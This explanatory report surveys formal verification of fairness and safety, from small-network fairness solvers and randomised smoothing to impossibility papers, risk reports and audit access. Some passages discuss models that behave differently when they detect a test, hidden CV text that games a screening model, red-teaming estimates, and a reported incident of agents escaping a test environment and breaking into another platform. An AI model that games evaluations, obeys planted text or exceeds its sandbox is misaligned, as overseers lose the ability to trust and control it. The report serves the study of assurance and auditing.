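All four ranges contain the true range, so a range that is too wide can leave a question unanswered but can't produce a false proof.

### A hiring network, split step by step

Kim and colleagues illustrate their method with a tiny hiring network. It takes an interview score i from 1 to 5, years of experience e from 0 to 5, and m, which is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The applicant passes if

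0.2 × ReLU(2i + 0.5m + 1.2e) − ReLU(−0.2i + 0.7m + 0.4e)

is above zero. There are 30 combinations of interview score and experience, and so 30 pairs of a man and a woman to compare.

FairQuant first bounds the output between −0.2 and 2.64 for all the women and between −0.8 and 2.37 for all the men. Both ranges include passes and fails, so the result is undecided. FairQuant then estimates that the interview score affects the output most, and splits its range. For interview scores of 4 and 5, the output is between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. Everyone with these scores passes, which proves that 12 of the 30 pairs are fair. Another split proves that the six pairs with an interview score of 3 are also fair.

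The remaining 12 pairs are few enough to work out by hand. Six are fair, and the other six all favour the woman. For example, a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years' experience gets 0.12 and passes, while a man with the same record gets −0.48 and fails.

### How hard the problem is

Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network can violate a stated property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, for every network. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which is an open question.

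Some stronger claims about the difficulty of verification assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Any lower bound on verification time that rests on the hypothesis is therefore no longer supported. The NP-completeness result is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

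NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites experiments in which one common type of solver became a thousand to a million times faster from the early 2000s to today, through better algorithms and hardware.

### What the tools have proved

Biswas and Rajan tested Fairify on 25 networks that predict a person's income, credit risk or response to a bank's marketing. Sixteen came from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share their work. The networks had 10 to 318 neurons. An ordinary solver, given 30 hours per network, settled only one of them.

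Fairify divides the possible inputs into blocks, deletes the neurons that are always inactive within a block, and gives the remaining network to a solver. If the solver has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify also deletes neurons that seem to be inactive. A proof then covers only the reduced network, so Biswas and Rajan suggest that the developer use it instead of the original.

Fairify reached a verdict on 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes and on three more when given an hour. All 22 violated the fairness property, and the other three stayed undecided, so Fairify didn't prove any network fair. The counterexamples may be more useful to a developer than the verdict, although some describe unlikely people, such as two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week.

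A single counterexample doesn't show how common unfair treatment is, so FairQuant calculates what share of all possible inputs it can prove fair. Its most striking result is for GC-3, a credit-risk model, with age as the protected characteristic. The model has only nine hidden neurons (those between the inputs and the output), but its 20 inputs allow over 435 trillion possible individuals.

| | Fairify | FairQuant |
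|---|---|---|
| Inputs proved fair | 2.985% | 58.44% |
| Counterexamples found | 194 | 25,963 |
| Time | 8 minutes | 7 seconds |

Much of the difference comes from what the tools do when they find a counterexample. Fairify stops working on that block and leaves the rest of it undecided. FairQuant keeps splitting blocks and looks for counterexamples only once they are small. It still left 41.55% of the inputs undecided. It found violations in all 32 networks that Kim and colleagues tested.

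The 58.44% is a share of possible people, each counted equally, not of actual applicants. The data behind GC-3 describe only 1,000 borrowers. The model could treat many real borrowers unfairly if most of them fall in the undecided region, or none if they all fall in the certified region. Kim and colleagues say their method could weight people by how common they are, but they did not do this for these results.

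FairQuant also handled a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, the largest in these studies. The network predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data, with race reduced to white and non-white. In 101 seconds, FairQuant proved 97.59% of inputs fair and 2.40% unfair. The network has only six inputs, which makes this result less impressive. The percentages for all seven COMPAS networks are consistent with an input space of about 625 cells. If each cell is one combination of answers, a computer could test every combination with both race codes in 1,250 runs of the network.

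A result that shows no violations also needs checking. Akash and colleagues searched 20 of Fairify's networks with a different kind of solver and usually found more violations than Fairify did. They describe two of the bank networks as certified fair, but their own results include violations that Fairify found in both. Their solver had a time limit of 100 seconds, so they may have counted an unfinished search as a proof. A buyer should ask whether the solver completed its search, and use a second tool to look for violations.

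### Exact answers for tree ensembles

Many models that work with tables of data are tree ensembles rather than neural networks. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which applies a few tests, such as whether income is below a certain figure. This structure makes exact answers easier to get, because people with the same test results in every tree receive the same score. The model therefore divides all possible people into boxes with one score each.

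*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, December 2025) presents a method that uses these boxes. A solver finds pairs of boxes that have different decisions but contain people who differ only in a protected characteristic. The program then adds up the sizes of the affected regions. As it runs, it keeps an upper and a lower limit on the share of people treated fairly, so a user who stops it early still gets a guaranteed range.

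The method found the exact share in all 25 settings, taking 131 seconds on average. Three versions of FairQuant's approach, adapted to trees, finished within ten minutes in only five, six and nine settings. The models had 50 trees, each up to three questions deep. The computation needed rises steeply with model size because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially.

In a marketing model, changing a person's age made no difference for 91.8% of possible inputs. The figure was 100% for race and for gender in a model of income, and for gender in a model of law students' exam results. The program needed less than a tenth of a second for each of these three results. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why, but perhaps none of the trees in those models used the characteristic.

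A single decision tree is even easier to verify, since a verifier can compare its end points directly. Vidal and Ferry point out that several quite different models often predict almost equally well. A buyer who needs a proof can therefore ask whether a simpler model would be accurate enough.

### Training a network to have the property

A developer can try to make a network fair from the start instead of checking it after training. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, August 2025) presents a training method of this kind. It starts with a network whose weights are random and close to zero. Such a network isn't much use, but Fairify can prove that it is fair. The proof took between 2 and 38 minutes on six datasets.

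The network then learns from examples in which the program sometimes replaces a person's recorded race or sex with another value. The program sets the replacement rate so that, on average, the updates don't make the network depend on race or sex.

Zhang and Sun tested the trained networks by changing the protected characteristic of each person in the test data, and no prediction changed in any of nine comparisons. With ordinary training, between 25.6% and 96.8% of predictions stayed the same. Their method lowered average accuracy from 80.8% to 80.2%, but on the COMPAS data accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. In further tests, predictions also stayed the same for networks with one to nine hidden layers. Zhang and Sun also trained a network with about 8.4 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but reported only its accuracy, 84.9%.

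The paper's proof is too weak to show that the final networks are fair, though it calls them provably fair. Its main theorem is that a fair network is "expected to be" fair after one update, because the unwanted effects average out. But each real update uses a limited random sample, so a small effect can remain, and training involves many updates. The paper shows that larger samples make large deviations less likely, but this doesn't rule them out. A verifier could determine whether the final network is fair, if it finished in time.

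| Method | Largest model | Result for that model |
|---|---|---|
| Fairify (Biswas and Rajan) | 318 neurons, 16 inputs | Violation found |
| FairQuant (Kim and colleagues) | 10,000 hidden neurons, 6 inputs | 97.59% of inputs proved fair, 2.40% proved unfair |
| Tree ensembles (Zhao and colleagues) | 50 trees, up to three questions deep | Exact share of inputs treated fairly |
| Fair training (Zhang and Sun) | About 8.4 million parameters | Accuracy of 84.9%, with no fairness result reported |

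### Postcodes and other stand-ins

Leaving the protected characteristic out of the model's inputs is a much easier way to get a perfect proof. If f doesn't depend on g, then f(x, g) = f(x, g′) for everyone, and no solver is needed. Zhang and Sun compared their method with four others, but none of those left the characteristic out, so it isn't clear how much their training adds.

The proof is easy because this definition of fairness requires so little. Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of a city, and the rest live in the south. A screening tool that selects 50% of applicants from the north and 20% from the south would select 44% of group A and 26% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.59. Race is not an input to the tool, so a verifier can prove that changing an applicant's race never changes the decision, even though the tool uses postcode as a stand-in for race.

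The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied didn't use race, so it would have passed this test for every possible patient. It still gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients, because it predicted costs.

A verifier can also check whether the decision stays the same when race and postcode both change. Fairify accepts such queries, and one of its tests treats people as similar even if their marital status differs. But someone has to think of each stand-in for race. A model that can't use postcode might get much the same information from an applicant's school or previous employer. If the list of stand-ins grows long enough, it will include things the employer has good reason to consider.

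Sometimes the data don't allow one attribute to be tested separately from another. One widely used German credit dataset records sex and marital status in a single field, with values such as "male, single". The verifier can't change sex while holding marital status fixed, so a counterexample might reflect either.

### Proofs about groups need a population

Comparing selection rates does reveal the postcode problem. But to prove anything about those rates, the verifier has to supply a model of how common each kind of applicant is in the population.

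FairSquare, which Aws Albarghouthi and colleagues published in 2017, represents the population as a short program that generates people at random. It calculates guaranteed limits on the ratio of two groups' selection rates and narrows them until both are above or both are below the required value. Justicia, which Bishwamittra Ghosh and colleagues published in 2021, instead assigns probabilities to the inputs and uses a solver for logical formulas with random variables. It can find which combinations of protected characteristics have the highest and lowest selection rates.

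A verifier could prove different impact ratios for the small hiring network, depending on the population assumed. If all 30 combinations of interview score and experience are equally common among men and women, 28 out of 30 women pass (93%) and 22 out of 30 men (73%), so the impact ratio is 0.79, just below four-fifths. If every applicant has an interview score of at least 3, everyone passes and the ratio is 1.

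A vendor that chose the population could therefore determine whether the system counts as fair. A regulator should ask for the population model along with the proof and compare it with real applicants. That comparison relies on a sample, so the claim about real applicants is partly statistical, even if the proof is rigorous.

### Why these proofs don't extend to language models

None of these results applies to a language model that an employer uses to read CVs. The networks above have at most 20 inputs, each with a known range. A passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions, while the credit model has about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible people to cover. Leading language models are also far larger than the networks in these studies, and use kinds of calculation that these tools don't handle. Biswas and Rajan say that models of text and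 images would need a different approach.

Even a solver with unlimited computing power can only prove a property that has been formally defined. In a table, race is one column, and the verifier can change it without changing the others. In a CV, a name, school, language or club membership can suggest race, and no formula defines which changes would produce an otherwise identical applicant of another race. Testers of language models therefore use random samples of prompts, which support only statistical certificates.

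An employer could still give part of the job to a model small enough to verify. A language model might turn each CV into a dozen fields, such as years of experience and relevant qualifications, and a small tree ensemble could use them to make the decision. A verifier could then prove properties of how the ensemble uses the fields, but not of how the language model fills them in. The proof would still be correct if the language model put women at a disadvantage by recording fewer years of experience for them than for men with the same careers.

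## Proving that a system is safe and secure

The fairness proofs above covered every possible applicant. Safety and security claims need the same coverage, because a single bad case refutes them. In security, an opponent also searches for that case. Suppose that one in every 10,000 possible phrases, hidden in a CV, would make the screening tool award the top score. A tester who tries 1,000 random phrases has a 90% chance of finding none that work, but an applicant who tries 30,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one and can then share it with other applicants. The unchanged tool's failure rate would then jump from almost zero to the share of applicants who use the phrase.

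### Why "safe" is hard to specify

Proving that a system is safe requires an exact definition of safety, and there is no agreed one. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, describes participants using the word in at least three ways. Some meant limits on what the system does, such as a car never exceeding the speed limit. Others meant resistance to attackers, or the effect on the people who deal with the system. The definitions ranged from rules that a program could check to "bad things do not happen". The harm also depends on the setting. Water spilled by a robot is a nuisance in a laboratory but could injure someone frail at home.

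Safety is harder to define for a chatbot than for a car. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities that more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed at a conference, points out that some biology protocols serve both harmless and harmful experiments. A user can also split a harmful task into steps that are each harmless. Checking each answer separately therefore can't prove that a chatbot never helps anyone do harm, because the harm can depend on what the user does with several answers, perhaps from different chatbots.

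Verifiers mostly prove something narrower. The usual property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input x leave the model's answer the same:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance r of x

Robustness is only a proxy for safety. A model that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and makes the same mistake for every similar image, is robust but unsafe.

### Randomised smoothing

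The solvers and interval bounds of the previous section work on small networks. Randomised smoothing works on much larger ones, because the verifier only has to run the model, not analyse its internals. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard formula in 2019.

The verifier takes an image and adds random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The model classifies the noisy copy, and the verifier repeats this many times and takes the majority answer. This whole procedure counts as a new, "smoothed" model. If the original model gives the majority answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, then no change to the image smaller than

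R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed model's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a normal distribution below it. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius R is about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image moves the whole cloud. The worst case for the verifier is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the cloud's movement. If 90% of the cloud is on the near side, the centre is 1.28σ, or 0.64, from the boundary. Once the centre has moved that far, half the cloud is past the boundary and the majority is about to flip. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other shape of boundary would let the attacker flip the majority with a smaller change.

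The exact value of p is unknown, so the verifier estimates a lower limit from the sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius is 2.01. A hundred times as much computing therefore increases the radius by less than half. The certificate combines a theorem about every small change with an estimate that could be wrong, so unlike a solver's proof, it is not absolute.

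The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value in the image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, which here range from 0 to 1.

| Change to the image | Distance | Within a radius of 0.64? |
|---|---|---|
| One colour value of one pixel changes by half its range | 0.5 | Yes |
| Every value rises by 0.1% of its range | 0.39 | Yes |
| Every value rises by 1% of its range | 3.9 | No |
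| A white sticker of 20 by 20 pixels covers a black area | 35 | No |

A radius of 0.64 does not cover even a slight brightening of the picture. *Science of Safe AI* similarly criticizes research on attacks for often considering only small changes measured in this way, whereas a real camera's images can include rain, fog and objects that people have altered. A developer can get a larger radius by adding more noise, but the model then makes more mistakes on the blurred images. A model that gives every image the same answer gets the largest radius, even though it is useless.

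This kind of radius loses most of its meaning for text, because a little noise cannot be added to a word in a CV, such as "managed". Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, and a verifier can add noise to those. But an attacker edits words, and swapping a single word can change the numbers by more than the radius allows.

A version of smoothing for text deletes words at random. Suppose the verifier makes many copies of a 100-word passage, keeps only ten random words in each, and takes the model's majority answer. If an attacker replaces three words, about 73% of the possible copies contain none of the three, so the attack can affect at most about 27% of the answers. A majority of 78% would survive any such attack. However, the model has to work from a tenth of the text, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds a paragraph. Some small edits should also change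 the answer, such as replacing "passed" with "failed" in a job application, which could make the applicant unsuitable. According to *Science of Safe AI*, strong bounds for language models remain difficult to achieve in practice.

### Is proof impossible in principle?

Several papers from 2026 argue that the difficulty is theoretical as well as practical. The clearest, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), describes an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who can read the code and decides whether each program may run. A program must never perform some forbidden operation, such as opening a safe.

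Suppose the rule is that a program must never open a safe. A program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program obeys the rule exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. A similar program could search for a solution to any other puzzle and open the safe if it finds one. If a method could confirm that a program obeys the rule whenever it does, it could also confirm that a program never stops whenever that is true. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules this out. Violations are easier to confirm, because anyone can run the program until the safe opens. For two other rules, that output must not depend on a secret and that every request must eventually get an answer, Pérez-Acle shows that no method can confirm all the violations either.

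The theorem assumes that programs can express any computation and run for ever with unlimited memory. It also assumes that the rule concerns visible behaviour, and that the gatekeeper needs finite, checkable evidence for each verdict. If programs have a time limit, the gatekeeper can get the right answer by running each program until the limit. No gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, because a program could run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the verdict implies.

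Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Among 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of them. This offers little reassurance in security, where an opponent may write the program. But a checker can reject any program it can't prove safe. The Linux kernel does this with eBPF programs, which are small add-ons to the kernel. Its checker rejects some harmless programs, and users accept this.

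*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) claims that no algorithm for certifying that an AGI is safe can always be right, always reach a verdict and run in a reasonable time all at once. The paper assumes that an AGI can perform any computation and can rewrite itself without restriction. Its main tool is Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

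A developer, however, needs a verdict on only one system. A language model with fixed weights and a maximum input length has a finite number of possible inputs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier could in principle check any fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, but objects that the search could take impossibly long. The supporting theorem overstates this difficulty. It assumes that P ≠ PSPACE, a widely believed conjecture that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory can't be solved in a modest amount of time. The paper concludes that no method can be faster than exponential, but the assumption would rule out only methods whose running time grows as a polynomial.

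A property can have a short proof even when there are too many cases to examine. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. It still takes one line to prove that a bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one, because every diagonal move keeps it on the same colour.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results on how hard verification is for whole classes of models. Besides the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks, it cites one for an idealised kind of transformer (the design behind most language models), where checking even simple properties can require memory that grows exponentially. This result too concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular model is hard to verify. For a real language model, the obstacles are its size and the lack of an exact statement of what to prove, which are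 serious but don't amount to a mathematical proof that verification is infeasible.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its next rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. One condition is that the rewriting rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Another is that a program that never produces any output counts as unsafe. This doesn't fit a rule such as "never open the safe", which a program with no output would obey, though a small change to the proof would cover such rules.

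A system can have a lasting guarantee even if its behaviour keeps changing, contrary to the paper's conclusion. A delivery robot could keep rewriting its route planner for ever, while fixed code that the planner can't alter caps its speed at 20 kilometres an hour. The proof that the robot obeys the limit holds however the planner changes. Gumbau Mezquita would reply that a system with such restrictions is no longer fully general, but then the conclusion depends partly on how "fully general" is defined.

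### Unprovable records

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) looks at single decisions instead of whole systems. Each decision is represented by a record of the input, the system's output and the policy that the output should follow. The record's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a record containing a noisy camera image has high complexity.

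The theorem covers any proof system that proves only true statements, can express statements about compliance and complexity, and has proofs that a computer can list. For every large enough n, such a system can't prove that any specific record both complies with the policy and has a complexity above n. If it could, a short program could search the proofs for such a record and print it, so the record's complexity would be n or less.

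That argument is correct, but Hasan wrongly concludes that no verifier can certify all complex records that comply. The verifier can't prove that such a record is complex, but it doesn't need to prove that to certify compliance. If the policy is that a car must stay at least 20 metres behind the one in front, a verifier can compare the recorded distance with 20 and certify every compliant record, however noisy the rest of the data. The conclusion also conflicts with Hasan's own remedy, which is to attach a proof of compliance to each record, because it implies that some compliant records have no such proof.

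### Models that behave differently under test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is about testing models that can tell when they are being tested, rather than about proofs. In its toy example, an agent must cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but in use only half the layouts do. An agent that takes risky shortcuts only where guardrails are scarce will pass every test.

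The theorem assumes that the tester sees only a finite set of interactions, that a model's behaviour may depend on signs that it is in a test, and that two possible models behave identically in the test but differently elsewhere. The tester therefore can't use the test to tell those two models apart. The last assumption is almost the same as the conclusion, so the theorem adds little to the lava example. Santos-Grueiro does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility, and it doesn't apply to evidence from inside the model.

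The paper also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between test and use, which is more helpful:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference in the probability of any response between the test and real use, and I measures how much the model's input reveals about whether it is in a test. Suppose the best possible guess from the input is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. I is then about 0.005, so the probability of any response can be at most ten percentage points higher in use than in the test. If the guess is right 95% of the time, the limit is 99 points, which is almost no limit. A developer who makes tests hard to tell from real use therefore gets stronger evidence from them, even without knowing what the model would do if it detected a test.

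There is some evidence that this matters in practice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Their scores may have improved because they had learned what a test looks like.

### Guarantees with numbers

The *Singapore Consensus* proposes numerical limits on risk, like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. A guarantee that a system meets such a limit has the form "under these assumptions, the probability of this failure is at most ε". Formal verification is the special case where ε is zero.

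Establishing a small ε by testing alone takes many cases. By the zero-failure bound, a tester would need about three million random cases without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Engineers can sometimes establish such a low rate with fewer tests by combining the failure rates of separate parts. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer in one case in 1,000, and a filter misses one in 1,000 of those answers. Together they let a forbidden answer through in one case in a million, as long as the answers in use resemble the ones in the test. An attacker will look for the kind of forbidden answer that the filter misses. If the filter misses nearly all answers of that kind, it adds almost no protection against that attacker, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer holds.

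According to the *Singapore Consensus*, current methods cannot give strong assurances of this sort about how the most advanced systems behave. It suggests building systems so that at least some parts can be formally verified. For example, researchers could extract a procedure that a model has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and verify the code. This works only for knowledge that someone can write down, such as how to steer a rocket, and not for abilities that people can't spell out, such as recognising their own mother.

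### Proofs about the software around a model

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes proving properties of the software around a model rather than the model itself. Its agenda draws on the views of more than 20 experts and officials, who ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance.

Gekker and colleagues propose a network with a proven limit on how much data any process can send out. If a company's model takes up one terabyte and the network lets at most one gigabyte a day leave the building, copying the whole model out through that network would take about 1,000 days. The limit holds whether the sender is a thief, a careless employee or the model itself, because the proof is about the network code, not anyone's intentions. They also propose proofs that an AI agent can read and write only the files it has permission for, that one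 agent can't interfere with another except through an agreed interface, and that the log of an agent's actions is complete.

These properties are much easier to specify than "safe". "Agent A can send messages to agent B but not to agent C" is either true or false of a network. Producing verified software used to take specialists a lot of work, and Gekker and colleagues expect AI that writes code to reduce it. Everett Smith, a co-author, co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand the market for such tools. But other people can check the proofs, so the case for this approach doesn't rely on anyone's opinion.

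The guarantees cover only the software itself. A limit on outgoing data would not prevent a rival from training a copy on the model's ordinary answers, which Gekker and colleagues call an open problem. The screening tool's vendor could prove that the model can't alter other applicants' files or send emails, whatever a CV instructs it to do. But hidden text in a CV could still win the applicant the top score, because the model is permitted to give scores.

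### What attack testing can establish

When nobody can prove a security claim, companies ask experts to attack the system, which is known as red-teaming. A successful attack refutes the claim and shows the developer what to fix. An unsuccessful one is much harder to interpret, because the zero-failure bound doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and the next attacker may think of an attack the experts didn't.

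Comparing the flaws found by two teams gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose team A finds 20 flaws and team B, working separately, finds 15, with 10 flaws on both lists. Team B found half of team A's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, leaving about five. But this assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. A flaw that takes rare skill or months of work to discover will escape both teams and won't be counted in the estimate, so there could be more flaws even if the two lists were identical.

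A failed attack is also weak evidence of security if the red team had no real chance of succeeding. Gekker and colleagues report that companies often give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may try and don't make sure that the flaws they find get fixed. No commercial service can fully imitate the best-funded government hackers. The paper calls for written standards on the team's expertise, time and permissions, with deadlines for repairs (two weeks for urgent flaws, for example) and a second round of attacks to check them. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and could gain from such standards. Still, without those details a buyer can't judge how thorough a test was.

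Testers have the same trouble showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and people often discover unexpected ones only after a system is released.

### Anthropic's risk report

Since developers can't prove that their most capable models are safe, some publish arguments that the risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an argument about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some other forms of misalignment. These are judgements of likelihood, and the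 report lists reasons why they could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of their training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

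Jurkovic and colleagues therefore accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. A model can be harmless because it wouldn't do serious damage or because it couldn't, and their agreement rests mostly on the models' inability to do it. That is a reasonable basis for judging the models of July 2026, but it gets weaker with each more capable model, whereas good evidence about what models would do might also apply to later ones.

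Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think that the report adequately supported this conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

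The limits on capability may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

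## Access to the system, trust in its owner and checks after release

An outsider who reviews a company's case for safety, as METR did with Anthropic's, can judge only what the company lets them see. The same is true of someone auditing a screening tool, who might receive a login, a copy of the model, its training data or just a table of past decisions. Each kind of access supports different conclusions.

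### What each kind of access permits

With query access, an assessor sends inputs to a system and sees the outputs. Some researchers define audits this way, including the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, who describes an audit as a way to understand a system "without direct access to the internals of that system" (quoted in Scheffler, *Opening AI's black box*, 2026). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access, because such access gives evidence about the particular system under audit.

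Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that assessors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. An assessor who has the model's weights can mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers and train it further to see what it can do. One who also has the training data, code and documentation can examine how the developer built it.

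| Access | What it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Performance tests, counterfactual pairs, certificates from random samples, most attack testing | How the system treated real people |
| Model internals | Solvers' proofs, stronger attacks | Whether real people resemble the cases in the proof |
| Training data | Checks for contamination and for a biased prediction target | How the finished model behaves |
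| Real decisions and outcomes, by group | Impact ratios, error rates, calibration | What caused a gap |

One kind of access often can't replace another. Someone with a complete copy of the health-care algorithm but no medical records could not have measured its bias. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, describe a similar limit in France, where the campaign group La Quadrature du Net investigated the family benefits agency's fraud-detection model. The group knew how the model worked but had no records of real claimants, so it rebuilt the model and tested it on invented claimants. Such a test can show which kinds of people the model treats as suspicious, but not how many people it affected.

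Testing a system for discrimination sometimes requires only modest access to it. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowance using only counts of its right and wrong decisions by gender. The analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

An agency can even add random noise to such counts to protect privacy. With differential privacy, the standard method, the published figures reveal almost nothing about any one person. In Zaccour and colleagues' simulated audits, noise that changed each count by two people on average was very unlikely to mislead an auditor, even with only 1,000 people in the data. In the earlier hiring example, that much noise would move the 14-point gap by about one point. Removing information from individual records was riskier, because auditors could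 be misled if they had to query the model with records that lacked a single important input.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

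Access to the model's internals helped little in measuring a fairness gap. Greater access cut the average error by one to three percentage points, while more queries cut it by four to ten points, provided the auditing network was large enough. A gap in selection rates is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so it can be estimated from the outputs alone.

A second experiment tested whether the auditing network could detect if a company had reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different input. The network did no better than guessing when it was given only yes-or-no answers, however many it received. With full access, its score rose to about 0.7 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

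A third experiment tested how well detectors could identify lies told by four language models. With 100 transcripts and one layer of the model's internal values, the detectors scored 0.92 on average, slightly better than with 3,000 transcripts and no internal values (0.90). But on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, the average fell to 0.67, even with full access and the most data.

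The models audited in the first two experiments had only five inputs and used artificial data, so the exact figures won't carry over to commercial systems. The broad result is still useful to a regulator. An auditor should negotiate for more queries if they want to compare selection rates, or for access to the model's internals if they doubt the company's answers.

### What auditors get in practice

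Developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often get only query access to the most advanced systems, and that when they can test a model before release, they rarely get it more than a few weeks ahead. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found some improvement, including longer tests and access to models' written reasoning. But outside evaluators still tended to get days instead of weeks, and they often couldn't verify the information they were given. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, a term that is open to dispute.

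Outside investigators may get little access even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

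### Why the owner's word is not enough

More access doesn't help if the owner controls what the auditor examines. A vendor can supply the test data, decide which version to submit and hire the auditor. The review that pymetrics funded, for example, covered only seven of its models. New York's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor, but the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

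The model that an auditor examined can also differ from the one that makes decisions about people.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that regulators often have to give a company notice before an audit, so the company has time to prepare. Data from the owner can also be wrong, intentionally or not. Researchers in a data-sharing programme with Meta found inconsistencies in the company's data. The paper suggests that auditors keep their own secret set of cases with known answers and compare the system's responses with those answers. An auditor of the screening tool could also submit some CVs through an ordinary employer's account and check that the decisions match those in the audit.

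### Checking fairness without seeing the model

The owner could give the model to a third party that both the owner and the public trust, such as a government laboratory, which would test it and publish the result. *Verifiable Fairness* (2023) calls this a big assumption, because the third party sees people's sensitive data and possibly the model's parameters, and everyone has to trust it not to misuse them.

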